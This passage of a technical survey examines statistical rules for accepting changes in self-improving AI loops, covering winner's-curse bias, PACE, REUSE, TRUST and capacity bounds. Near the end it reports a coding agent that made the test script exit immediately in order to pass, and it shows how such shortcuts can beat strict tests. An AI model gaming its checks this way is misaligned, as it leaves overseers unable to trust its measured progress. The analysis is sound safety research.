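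That is far fewer false acceptances, but real improvements also become harder to accept as the rounds go on. After 100 rounds, the incumbent's stored score is about 70%, although its true performance is still 50%. A candidate with a true performance of 60% would have to solve at least 29 of the 40 tasks to replace it, which would happen only about 7% of the time. If the loop scored both systems afresh, the candidate would outscore the incumbent nearly four times in five. A lucky score in an archive of stored results, such as SICA's, can block better versions in the same way.

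Rescoring on the same tasks averages out only the random variation between runs. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) found that greedy loops reusing a set of 40 tasks accepted 13 to 21 changes per run when no large improvement was available. Between 72% and 100% of those changes failed to raise accuracy on separate tasks.

### Writing candidates in response to earlier scores

Reusing tasks causes a further problem when the proposer learns from the results, and it needs very little information for this to happen. As an extreme example, suppose an evaluation set has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the proposer writes programs that turn the text of each question into an arbitrary but repeatable answer. Every program has a true accuracy of 50%. The proposer keeps those that answer more than 50 questions correctly and stops when it has 51 of them, after about 111 attempts. The programs it keeps score about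 54 on average, purely by luck.

The proposer then submits one more program, which takes a majority vote among those 51. Each voter has about a 54% chance of being right on any of the 100 questions, and the majority has about a 73% chance, so the combined program scores about 73. On new questions, the voters and the majority are each right only half the time.

A program that answers at random would score 73 or more less than once in 100,000 attempts. Even after a standard correction for all 112 tests, the result would look like overwhelming evidence of ability. The correction fails because the proposer built the last program using earlier results on the same questions. Sun and colleagues point out that standard tests assume the choice of candidate doesn't depend on the evaluation set.

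A language model can do something similar without trying to game the score. If it merges prompt rules from the best earlier candidates, it may collect several that each happened to help on a few test tasks. But the voting example is close to a worst case, and Sun and colleagues note that reused benchmarks often show less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

Overfitting of this kind is a familiar problem in ordinary machine learning. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validation error. Cross-validation repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. On average over 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each, the cross-validation error kept falling. The true error, which they could estimate because they had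 generated the data themselves, fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose as the tuning increasingly fitted accidents of the sample.

They explain this by splitting the error of a selection score into two parts. If g is the estimated performance of a system and G its true performance, then

E[(g − G)²] = (E[g] − G)² + Var(g)

A score's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, or how much the score changes from one sample to another. A score that is five points too low for every candidate still ranks them correctly, but a score that is right on average can rank them badly if it varies widely. Low variance may therefore matter more than lack of bias for choosing between candidates.

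More settings to tune gave the search more ways to exploit that variance. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of their classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version had one scale setting for all input variables, and the flexible version had a separate setting for each. The flexible version could reproduce the simple one exactly, so its best possible settings could not be worse. After tuning, however, the simple version was significantly better on most datasets, and the flexible version on only one. On the heart dataset, the flexible version had the better selection score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but misclassified 22.8% of test examples, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

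The damage was also hidden by a common shortcut, in which some researchers tuned their settings once on all the data, then used cross-validation to measure performance with those settings fixed. On all 13 datasets, this gave an error estimate 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points lower than repeating the tuning inside each fold. The classifier had only two settings to tune, yet the difference was often as large as the gap between competing algorithms. To measure what a search achieves, an evaluation has to keep its test data out of both tuning and training.

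### Estimating performance after a search

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues apply this idea to searches over prompts and programs for language models. They ask how well the winner would do on new tasks, on average, if a developer reran the whole search with the same budget. In their notation, this is

θ(B) = E[μ(W_new, â(B; D))]

where D is the set of development tasks, B is the search budget, â is the configuration that the search returns, and μ is its expected score on a new task W_new. The average covers different development sets and random choices in the search, so θ describes the search procedure and not one lucky winner.

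The SIREN method estimates a narrower quantity without rerunning the search. It freezes a shortlist of configurations and randomly splits a separate pool of tasks in half ten times. In each split, it uses results on one half to choose a weight for every configuration and results on the other half to measure the performance of the weighted mixture. SIREN averages the ten estimates. It then randomly reweights the tasks many times to calculate a confidence interval, which includes the uncertainty from choosing the weights. In the simulation with 50 identical candidates, its estimate was 0.3 points too low, whereas the best score was 4.0 points too high.

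The experiments on real models used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They covered 176 combinations of 11 models, two subjects, two search methods and four budgets. The best score exceeded the reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. In 167 cases, SIREN correctly identified whether tuning had beaten the default configuration, compared with 109 for the best score.

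These figures exaggerate the winner's curse, because the reference value is the performance of SIREN's weighted mixture. A configuration's weight is proportional to exp(score), with scores between 0 and 1, so one that scores 0.1 higher gets only about 11% more weight. The mixture is therefore close to a random pick from the shortlist, and a developer who deploys the top scorer may do better than the mixture.

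Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared each method with a reference for its own selection rule and found almost equal average absolute errors, 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both methods were right about tuning in 165 cases. But this comparison treats the observed results as the whole population of tasks, so it cannot detect luck already present in them. The simulations are better evidence that the winner's curse exists and grows with search, but its size in the MMLU-Pro searches remains unclear.

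A smaller experiment checked SIREN's estimates against law questions that neither the search nor SIREN had used. Over 20 reruns of the search with one model, SIREN estimated 32.7% accuracy for its mixture, which scored 32.0% on the unused questions. SIREN can give a more realistic report of accuracy after a search ends, but it does not decide which changes a loop should accept during the search.

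### What larger sets, corrections and fresh tasks can fix

A larger evaluation set reduces all the errors that come from sampling tasks, but the errors shrink slowly as the set grows. Cutting the best-of-eight overstatement from 11 points to one would take about 5,000 tasks instead of 40. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of $350 for 60 tasks, evaluating each candidate would cost about $29,000. A larger set also weakens the voting trick. With 10,000 questions instead of 100, a vote among 51 lucky programs would score only about 52%, although a proposer could recover most of the advantage by trying roughly 100 times as many programs.

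Sun and colleagues measured the effect of a larger evaluation set in a loop that used a language model to improve a program for classifying forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, the loop tested up to eight edits and accepted the best one if it beat the current program. Across 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples, the loop made 75 false acceptances and overstated the final gain by an average of 0.43 points. With 10,000 examples, the overstatement fell to 0.15 points, but the loop still made 71 false acceptances, probably because the rule accepts any lead, however small, so an edit with almost no effect has a good chance of being accepted. The final systems were still about seven points better than the original in both cases.

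A fixed correction for multiple tests requires stronger evidence for each candidate. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the allowed error rate by the number of planned tests. For 20 tests and a total error rate of 5%, each candidate must pass at the 0.25% level. This controls errors from choosing among candidates and from repeated rounds, but the designer has to set the number of tests in advance.

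The forest-cover loop could make 1,600 comparisons, so a Bonferroni rule had to test each one at about the 0.003% level. To pass an exact test at that level, a candidate that solved every task the incumbent solved would still have to solve at least 15 that the incumbent failed. With 2,000 evaluation examples, the loop using this rule gained only 2.35 points, compared with 7.04 for the loop that accepted any lead. With 10,000 examples, the Bonferroni loop gained 6.90 points, so the stricter test reduced the gain only slightly when data were plentiful. The rule made no false acceptances with either evaluation set, but it does not guarantee protection against them when candidates are built from earlier results.

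Fresh tasks in every round solve that problem if the loop draws them after the proposer has finished writing. The program that took a majority vote would drop back to about 50%. But 100 rounds with 40 tasks each would need 4,000 tasks with reliable answers or tests, and the loop would have to run the incumbent on every new set for a fair comparison. Fresh tasks also don't fix the other errors. The best of eight equal candidates still looks 11 points better than it is, and a greedy rule still accepts nearly half of all useless changes.

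As a compromise that requires fewer fresh tasks, a loop can choose a candidate on the old tasks and use fresh ones only to confirm the winner. If fresh tasks are scarce, it can instead limit the information the proposer gets from each test, as the reusable holdout and Sun and colleagues' REUSE method do.

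## Statistical tests for accepting a change

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Suppose the incumbent solves 50 of 100 tasks and a candidate solves 60. If the loop tested them on different tasks, the candidate's tasks may have been easier. Running both versions on the same tasks rules that out and also shows which tasks account for the lead. The candidate might solve everything the incumbent solved plus ten more, or it might solve 30 tasks the incumbent failed and fail 20 the incumbent solved.

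A greedy rule treats both cases alike because the totals are the same. A paired test ignores the tasks that both versions solved or both failed, since these give no evidence about which version is better. It counts the rest as wins and losses for the candidate. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each of those tasks is at best a fair coin toss for it. With n₊ wins among M such tasks, the p-value is

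p = P(at least n₊ heads in M tosses of a fair coin)

A candidate with ten wins and no losses has p ≈ 0.001, while one with 30 wins and 20 losses has p ≈ 0.10. A loop that requires p ≤ 0.05 would adopt the first and reject the second.

Statisticians call this the sign test, or the exact McNemar test. It is valid only if the loop fixes the number of tasks beforehand. Every task costs money, so stopping as soon as the answer is clear would save some. But checking p after each task gives a useless candidate another chance to pass, and with unlimited tasks it eventually would.

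### PACE: betting on the candidate

PACE allows early stopping by treating the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a bankroll of E = 1 and stakes a fraction λ of it on the candidate each time the two versions differ:

E ← E × (1 + λ(2w − 1))

Here w is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The loop accepts the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α, where α is the maximum acceptable error rate. If the tasks run out first, the incumbent stays.

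ZayxShawn uses λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, so a win multiplies the bankroll, E, by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the threshold is 20. Seven straight wins bring E to 17.1 and the eighth brings it to 25.6, so eight are enough. If the candidate loses once along the way, it needs ten wins, because nine would leave E at 19.2.

The threshold works because a useless candidate makes the game fair at best. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 unit leaves with at most 1 on average, whatever the stopping rule. If the bankroll reached 20 more than one time in 20, a gambler who stopped at that moment would average more than 1. So the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, even if the loop checks after every task. This result is Ville's inequality, and a bankroll of this kind is an e-process. The sign test needs only five straight wins at the 5% level, and the bankroll test needs three more because it allows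 stopping at any time.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on three Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models solved school mathematics problems using a prompt, and another language model proposed one edit to that prompt per round. The acceptance rule used 40 problems, and a separate set of 120 showed whether the accepted edits had helped.

In one set-up, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so the proposer could make one large improvement by removing it. Only the two larger models were tested, because the smallest could not do the problems even without the instruction. PACE accepted one change per run, and it was always a real improvement. The greedy rule accepted three or more per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. With the 1.5-billion model, both rules gained 57 percentage points. With the 3-billion model, PACE gained 74 points and the greedy rule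 54, but the greedy result varied so much over five runs that the difference could be chance. A sign test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE. PACE needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy rule.

The other set-up offered no large improvement, and random variation in the model's answers made the scores noisy. Here the greedy rule accepted the 13 to 21 changes per run described earlier. These changes lowered the smallest model's score by 4.9 points on average. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 3.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.0 over three runs, and the largest model lost nothing. PACE accepted at most one change across the three runs of each model.

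A strict test does well in both set-ups, because a gain of more than 50 points is easy to detect, and when no real improvement is available, a rule can succeed by rejecting everything. The trade-off is clearer with a milder version of the harmful instruction, whose removal raised the score by about 18 points. The greedy rule gained all 18, but 17% of its accepted changes were false. PACE gained 14 on average and accepted no false changes.

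PACE can miss smaller gains. To pass, a candidate must at some point be at least eight tasks ahead, which is 20 percentage points on a set of 40. A larger set does not always help, because with λ = 0.5 the bankroll tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks on which the versions differ. A candidate that solves 12% of tasks that the incumbent fails, and fails 8% that the incumbent solves, is four points better. But it wins only 60% of the differing tasks, so its bankroll will probably shrink. With a smaller stake, PACE would detect this gain but take longer to confirm large ones.

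The 5% limit also applies to each candidate separately, so false acceptances can still add up over a run. It assumes that a useless candidate has no better than even odds of winning each task where its result differs from the incumbent's. This assumption can fail when the proposer has learned from earlier results on the same tasks. The majority-vote program in the previous section scored about 73 out of 100 with a true accuracy of 50%, and it would usually pass PACE against an incumbent that really solves half the questions. ZayxShawn leaves this kind of dependence to be tested by experiment and claims no guarantee against it.

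### A single error budget for the whole run

The Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance of even one false acceptance in an entire run. Wu and colleagues give the run a total error budget δ and allow the k-th test to use

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

These shares never add up to more than δ, however long the run lasts. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most terms cancel and the first K shares total δ × [1 − 1/(K + 1)]. The chance of any false acceptance is at most the sum of the chances in the individual tests, so it cannot exceed δ, even if the tests are not independent. If the definition of performance also stays the same, every accepted change is a real improvement with probability at least 1 − δ.

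With δ = 0.05, the first test has a level of 0.025, the tenth about 0.00045 and the hundredth about 0.000005. To pass a sign test at these levels, a change needs 6, 12 and 18 wins respectively, with no losses. The required number of wins grows slowly because each extra win halves the p-value.

The guarantee depends on how the loop collects the evidence. It can search for promising candidates on development data, but it must freeze the chosen candidate and reserve αₖ before drawing new test data. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their share of the budget. Otherwise, a loop could restart after every disappointing result and test again at the more lenient first level.

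Wu and colleagues demonstrated the procedure by training an image classifier. Lowering the learning rate raised accuracy by 11.7 points on development images and 11.9 points on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool, so the system adopted the new classifier. The next candidate gained 0.43 points on the development images, but the system rejected it after it had 401 wins and 405 losses against the adopted classifier in the confirmation test. In a final check on unused images, the candidate's advantage was 0.04 points, so rejecting it sacrificed almost no accuracy.

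They also compared the whole-run budget with testing each candidate separately at 5%. In simulations of 2,000 runs with 40 rounds each, the separate tests led to a false acceptance in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under the budget. Nearly all the errors that the budget prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect. The separate tests accepted a harmful change in at most one run out of 2,000. The budget also blocked some real improvements, and final performance was lower in all four settings. In one setting, it accepted 5.0 useful changes per run instead of 5.4 and needed about 20% more evaluations.

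Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on this design and spends the budget as

δₖ = δ₀ / [Z × k × log²(k + 1)], with Z ≈ 3.39

This leaves slightly more for tests late in a long run and less for earlier ones. The hundredth test gets 0.0000069 instead of 0.000005, while the tenth gets 0.00026 instead of 0.00045. Sengupta also lowers the measured gain in case adopting a change alters the tasks or data the agent later meets. The statistical tools are well established, but Sengupta leaves open whether combining them keeps a self-modifying system safe. With a reduced version of the architecture, one model solved 28 of 52 software tasks instead of 24, and another solved 34 instead of 29. Sengupta left the acceptance test out of those runs to save time, so the results are not evidence for it.

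### REUSE: reporting only the decision

Wu and colleagues' method requires new data for every test, which is a problem for benchmarks with a few hundred tasks. Sun and colleagues designed REUSE for loops that have only one fixed evaluation set. It uses a single budget to account for candidates that win by luck, repeated rounds, and adaptation to earlier results.

The proposer learns only which candidate the loop accepted, if any. It gets no scores or failed tasks from the evaluation set, so it must diagnose failures with separate development data. This would have stopped the majority-vote program, which the proposer built by finding out which random programs scored above 50. Under REUSE, the feedback on almost every random program would have been "rejected", whether or not it scored above 50.

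Decisions still reveal a little, so REUSE counts everything they could have revealed. Suppose the loop is in round t, it has accepted p changes so far, and every round has K candidates. The acceptances could have come in any p of the t − 1 earlier rounds, with any of K candidates winning each time, so there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds from t − 1. For any one of these histories, the proposer's next candidates do not otherwise depend on the evaluation tasks, so an ordinary test of them is valid. REUSE divides the budget among the tests in all possible histories:

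δₜ,ₚ = α × wₜ × vₚ / [C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

The weights wₜ = 1/[t(t + 1)] and vₚ = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] divide the budget across rounds and numbers of acceptances. The extra factor of K accounts for choosing among candidates in the current round.

Take round 10 after two acceptances, with one candidate per round and α = 0.05. Then wₜ is 1/110, vₚ is 1/12 and C(9, 2) is 36, which gives

0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36) ≈ 0.00000105

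or about one in a million. REUSE can spend half of this on the sign test and half on a lower bound for the size of the improvement. The candidate then needs 21 straight wins, which on 100 tasks is a 21-point gain without a single loss. With eight candidates per round, it would need 30.

Sun and colleagues also show that part of this strictness is unavoidable. For a broad class of rules that accept any change above a threshold, a proposer that sees only whether each change was accepted can eventually force a false acceptance unless the threshold rises at a comparable rate.

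They compared REUSE with seven other rules in the forest-cover experiment from the previous section and estimated true gains on 50,000 separate examples. The optimism gap is the gain measured on the evaluation set minus the estimated true gain. In the table, gains and gaps are in percentage points, and false acceptances are totals over 30 runs per rule.

| Rule | True gain (2,000 examples) | Accepted per run | False acceptances | Optimism gap | True gain (10,000 examples) | False acceptances |
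|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 | 7.19 | 71 |
| SICA-style archive | 6.36 | 12.3 | 72 | 0.34 | 6.56 | 62 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine-style archive | 3.89 | 6.4 | 34 | 0.06 | 4.03 | 18 |
| Elite population | 6.72 | 14.3 | 89 | 0.47 | 6.85 | 59 |
| Elite population with niches | 6.46 | 12.3 | 71 | 0.40 | 6.37 | 44 |
| Separate 5% tests ("PACE-style") | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 | 7.23 | 3 |
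| Bonferroni | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 7.19 | 0 |

The "PACE-style" rule is a sign test on the whole evaluation set, without the betting and early stopping that define PACE. It made very few errors. With 10,000 examples, it had the highest gain, but only by a tiny margin over best-of-K and REUSE.

From round 20 onwards, REUSE requires stronger evidence than the Bonferroni rule, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Yet with 2,000 examples it accepted more than twice as many changes and gained three times as much. The difference must therefore come from the early rounds or from better candidates. The proposer may have combined several small gains on the development data before submitting them. REUSE also allows a loop to choose one candidate per round on development data, which relaxes the threshold. The experiment shows that the complete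 REUSE procedure can work well, but not how much of the result comes from the budget formula.

### TRUST: limiting the share of bad changes

A rule that tries to prevent every false acceptance becomes very strict in a long run. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, set a looser target. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected proportion of bad changes among those accepted, which they call the false evolution rate:

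FER = E[F / max(R, 1)]

R is the number of accepted changes, and F is the number of those that lower true performance by at least a tolerance ε. In the main experiments, ε was 10 percentage points and the limit on the rate was 30%. The guarantee is weak because five accepted changes could each lower true performance by eight points, 40 in total, without any of them counting as an error.

Controlling a proportion lets the tests become easier after each acceptance, whereas in REUSE they become harder. The test level in round t is

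αₜ = ρₜ × Bₜ × (R + 1)

up to a fixed cap. Bₜ is the remaining budget, ρₜ is the share of it to spend now, and R counts earlier acceptances. If a 30-round run spends a budget of 0.30 evenly, each test has a level of 0.01 until the first acceptance. After three acceptances it is 0.04. A language model can raise or lower ρₜ after reading the proposed change and the history of the run. Its mistakes may waste budget but do not break the guarantee, because it makes the choice before seeing the new results.

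TRUST also bets on the candidate, but against the claim that the candidate is at least ten points worse. Each task multiplies the bankroll by

1 + η(Y − u)/u

where η is the stake and Y is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The boundary u starts at 0.45 and rises by β times the probability that the next task is a reused one. Gao and colleagues set β to 0.01, so u is 0.46 when every task is a reused one. With a stake of 0.5, a win then multiplies the bankroll by 1.59, a loss halves it and a tie multiplies it by 1.04. Ties count in the candidate's favour because a version that is ten points worse would produce more losses. At a level of 0.01, a change that had no effect at all would pass after 109 ties.

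The experiments covered two question-answering benchmarks (HotpotQA and DROP) and one programming benchmark (APPS), each with two language models. Every run lasted 30 rounds and used 200 tasks for validation and 300 for testing. The table gives averages over five runs, with gains and drops in percentage points. It counts an accepted change as false if the change did not improve the test score, which is a stricter definition than the one in the guarantee.

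| Benchmark and model | Greedy gain | PACE gain | TRUST gain | Greedy: false | TRUST: false | Greedy: largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.9 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 65% | 10% | 5.0 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 20.7 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 45% | 0% | 4.0 |
| DROP, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 35% | 0% | 5.4 |
| DROP, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 15.2 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 37% | 0% | 3.4 |
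| APPS, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.9 | 28.7 | 34.6 | 41% | 0% | 8.5 |
| APPS, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 28.0 | 26.2 | 26.5 | 50% | 7% | 3.6 |

On average, TRUST reduced the share of false acceptances from 45.59% to 2.78%. The largest drop in test performance during a run averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 for the greedy rule. Final gains were closer, at 24.8 points for TRUST and 23.6 for the greedy rule, which gained the most in two of the six settings. PACE had a lower average error rate than TRUST, about 1%, but gained less, at 22.4 points.

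Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes across all runs. They used general-purpose bounds that are much stricter than a sign test or a betting test. Even with all 200 validation tasks, one of these bounds requires a measured lead of about 19 points at the first test and 28 at the tenth, if the budget for test k shrinks as 1/[k(k + 1)]. The low number of acceptances is therefore weak evidence of how much a whole-run budget would restrict a more sensitive test.

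### The assumption behind TRUST's guarantee

TRUST reuses its 200 validation tasks, and the proposer may learn from earlier results on them. The proof therefore assumes a limit on how much this can inflate a bad candidate's results. If a candidate is truly at least ten points worse than the incumbent, its expected value of Y on a reused task is assumed to be at most 0.45 + β. With β = 0.01, such a candidate must still score at least eight points worse than the incumbent on those tasks, on average.

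The procedure does not enforce this. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 60% and the proposer again builds the majority-vote program, whose true accuracy is 50%. The program scores about 73% on the reused questions, so it looks 13 points better than the incumbent when it is actually at least eight points worse. The probability that TRUST accepts it could then be far higher than planned.

Most proposers will not exploit past results so efficiently, and a small correction may be enough for them. Gao and colleagues varied β on HotpotQA with the DeepSeek model. The share of accepted changes that were false fell from 23% without the correction to 10% with β at 0.01 and 0% with β at 0.03. Final gains were highest at 0.01, but only 0.6 points higher than without the correction. The choice of β clearly affects the error rate, but these results cannot confirm that the assumption holds, and the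 paper gives no way to estimate β from data.

REUSE also makes assumptions, but a developer can enforce the main one by blocking every channel to the proposer except the accept-or-reject decision. TRUST lets the proposer see more, which may produce better candidates, but its guarantee depends on a number that nobody knows.

### When false acceptances do damage

The experiments seem to give conflicting evidence on whether strict tests are worthwhile. In the forest-cover experiment, best-of-K made 75 false acceptances but ended with nearly the same true gain as REUSE, 7.04 points against 7.02. But ZayxShawn's smallest model lost almost five points under the greedy rule, and on HotpotQA the greedy rule finished 3.7 and 7.1 points behind TRUST.

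Much of the disagreement probably comes from the size of the evaluation sets. Suppose a candidate is five points worse than the incumbent and the two differ on 20% of tasks. With 40 tasks, the number ZayxShawn used, the candidate will still score higher about 19% of the time. With 200, the number Gao and colleagues had, this happens about 5% of the time, and with 2,000, less than once in a million. A greedy rule with 2,000 tasks can still accept many changes that have no effect or do slight harm, but it almost never accepts a seriously harmful one.

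The number of real improvements available also matters. In the forest-cover experiment, about four in five of the changes that best-of-K accepted were real improvements, enough to outweigh the rest. ZayxShawn's noisy set-up had little room for improvement, so gains could not make up for the errors. The type of change may also matter. The forest-cover loop adjusted a model's type, inputs and settings, and a later edit can replace a bad setting, while a bad instruction in a prompt may stay until a later edit happens to remove it.

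How strict the test is should depend on how people use the accepted versions. If the search runs in isolation and developers check the final agent before release, a greedy rule with a large evaluation set may be good enough, because temporary setbacks don't harm users and the greedy rule reached the highest gain in two of the six TRUST settings. If every accepted version goes straight into use, each setback affects people immediately. On APPS with the DeepSeek model, the greedy rule's largest drop averaged 8.5 points, even though it finished within a point of TRUST.

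### Improvements too small to confirm

All these tests reject many real improvements. TRUST accepted only 11% to 21% of the improving candidates it evaluated, while the greedy rule accepted 38% to 60%. TRUST could still achieve similar final gains, probably because a few large changes produced most of the progress and many smaller ones had overlapping benefits.

The harm would be greater for a search that depends on many small steps. If a candidate is two points better than the incumbent and their results differ on 10% of tasks, a single test at the 5% level needs about 1,500 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The tenth test under Wu and colleagues' whole-run budget needs about 4,300. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost per task, 1,500 tasks would cost about $9,000 for each version. Ten such improvements could add up to 20 points, and a loop with 100 tasks might reject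 all of them.

The combined effect of several changes is easier to detect than the effect of each one alone, so a loop can build the changes on development data and test them together. However, a bundle that helps overall may include a harmful change. A developer can also raise the significance threshold α when missing an improvement would be worse than adopting a useless change.

If the tests do not grow, a loop with a lifetime budget eventually reaches a point where it can still propose changes but never accept one. Under Wu and colleagues' schedule, if the two versions never differ on more than 20 tasks, even 20 straight wins are not enough from the 229th test onwards. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, reach a related conclusion for a rule that also limits changes on tasks the agent already solves. Near a perfect score, the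 remaining gains can be too small to outweigh the measurement error and the losses that the rule allows for. More evaluation data, or better evidence about a candidate's losses, can raise the score at which this happens.

### A valid test of the wrong score

Statistical tests control errors in estimating a score, but they do not check whether the score is a valid measure of improvement. ZayxShawn notes that PACE cannot confirm an improvement that its tasks do not cover. Wu and colleagues warn that an error budget cannot correct for a badly chosen objective or an evaluator that someone has changed.

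The coding agent that learned to make the test script exit at once would have 50 wins and no losses against an incumbent that solves 50 of 100 tasks. A fair coin would produce that record less than once in 10¹⁴ attempts. The agent would pass PACE after its eighth win and easily meet REUSE's requirement of 21 straight wins in round 10.

Stricter tests can shift selection towards candidates that game the score. A real repair to a search tool may add two points and fail because the gain could be noise, while a shortcut that adds 50 points passes at any significance level the loop is likely to use.

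## Why more editable parts make a score easier to fit

Each tool, rule or memory entry that a loop can add to an agent increases the number of agents the search can produce. Some of these would do well on the evaluation set by chance, and the luckiest of a billion agents will usually score higher than the luckiest of a thousand. Limiting this effect requires counting all the agents the search could have produced, not only those it tested.

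### Counting the agents in a library

Suppose a coding agent uses five components from a library of 20, and an engineer wrote all 20 before anyone chose the test tasks. There are 15,504 ways to pick the five. If the library grows to 200 components, there are about 2.5 billion.

For a single agent fixed in advance, the chance that its score on n tasks differs from its true performance by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. With M possible agents, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most M times as large. Setting that chance to δ and solving for ε gives

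ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the M agents then has a score within ε of its true performance. With 500 tasks and δ = 0.05, the allowance ε is:

| Agents the search can produce | M | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, fixed in advance | 1 | 6.1 points |
| Any 5 of 20 components | 15,504 | 11.5 points |
| Any 5 of 200 components | 2.5 billion | 15.9 points |
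| Any number of 20 components | 1 million | 13.2 points |
| Any number of 200 components | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 37.7 points |

At this confidence level, a score of 60% therefore guarantees a true performance of at least 48.5% for an agent from the small library, but only 44.1% for one from the large library. M is about 160,000 times larger for the large library, but the allowance is only 4.4 points larger because the formula uses the logarithm of M. The allowance rises much faster when the agent can use any number of components, since each component added to the library then doubles M. With five components from the library of 200, reducing the allowance to 11.5 points would take 950 tasks instead of 500.

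These are worst-case limits. Agents that share four of their five components will mostly solve the same tasks, so their scores vary less than the formula allows for. But the limits hold however the search picks its winner, even if it builds each candidate from earlier results. For example, the proposer of the majority-vote program in the section on repeated testing used about 111 pass-or-fail results, so it could have ended with any of about 2¹¹¹ programs. With 100 questions, the allowance for that many programs is 63 points, well above the program's 23-point overstatement.

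The library calculation also depends on the components existing before the results. If a language model writes a new component after reading the logs of failed tasks, M has to include everything it might have written in response to other logs. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, worked this out for text prompts. If a model's vocabulary has T tokens (words or pieces of words), the number of possible prompts grows roughly as T to the power of the prompt's length L. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between success on N test tasks and success in general is at most

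[√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))] / √N

for every prompt of up to L tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, limiting the gap to ten points would take about 945,000 tasks.

A better proof could reduce that number, but some dependence on length is unavoidable. Yu and colleagues construct a model and a set of tasks for which a long enough prompt makes the model solve almost every test task and almost no others. By their formula, 217 tokens are enough for 500 test tasks. The prompt encodes which tasks are in the test set, and the model is built to solve just those. Nobody builds real models this way, so the result shows what a long prompt could do in the worst case.

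### Measuring capacity when there are infinitely many versions

If a component has a continuous setting, M is infinite and counting no longer works. Learning theorists instead measure capacity, which is how many different behaviours the family of possible systems can produce on a finite set of examples.

A threshold rule returns "yes" when a number x is at least k, and "no" otherwise. There is a different rule for every value of k, but on three test numbers these rules can produce only four patterns of answers, because none of them can return "yes" for a small number and "no" for a larger one. A family of rules shatters a set of examples if it contains a rule for every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers to them. The family's VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it can shatter, which is 1 for threshold rules.

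Wang and colleagues use polynomials to illustrate how self-modification can raise this number. Their learner sorts points between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most d times, so it cannot fit d + 2 points whose labels alternate. It can fit any labels on d + 1 points, which makes the VC dimension d + 1. With degree 99, the learner can fit 100 examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so a perfect score on them is no evidence that it has learned anything.

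If a family has VC dimension K, then with probability at least 1 − δ every member's measured error on n examples is within

c × √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

of its true error, where c is a fixed constant. K plays the part that the logarithm of M played in the library calculation.

The learner in the example can switch to another optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the polynomial's coefficients), which changes how it searches but not which polynomials are available. It can also raise the degree by one whenever this increases its utility. The larger set of polynomials includes all the old ones, so the best available fit to the existing examples never gets worse. The VC dimension stays finite if the degree is capped, but otherwise a series of individually sensible changes can raise it indefinitely.

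### The reachable family

Wang and colleagues' main theorem, in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, concerns what they call the policy-reachable envelope, or the reachable family for short. It contains every predictor available in any version that the system could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes. It is usually larger than the family the system starts with and smaller than everything one could imagine it becoming. Their five kinds of self-modification affect it differently:

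| What the system changes | Example | Effect on the reachable family |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | A different optimizer | None, if the available predictors stay the same |
| Representation | Retrieval memories or code templates | Can enlarge it |
| Architecture | A separate planner or verifier | Enlarges it if the new structure can express more |
| Computing substrate | A different machine or memory limit | Usually none, but too little memory can prevent learning |
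| Selection of edits | A new rule for which edits to try or accept | Filters which versions the system reaches |

The memory limit can matter even for very simple families. Threshold rules on the whole numbers have a VC dimension of 1 and are easy to learn, but a machine with a fixed number of memory states cannot store arbitrarily many different thresholds.

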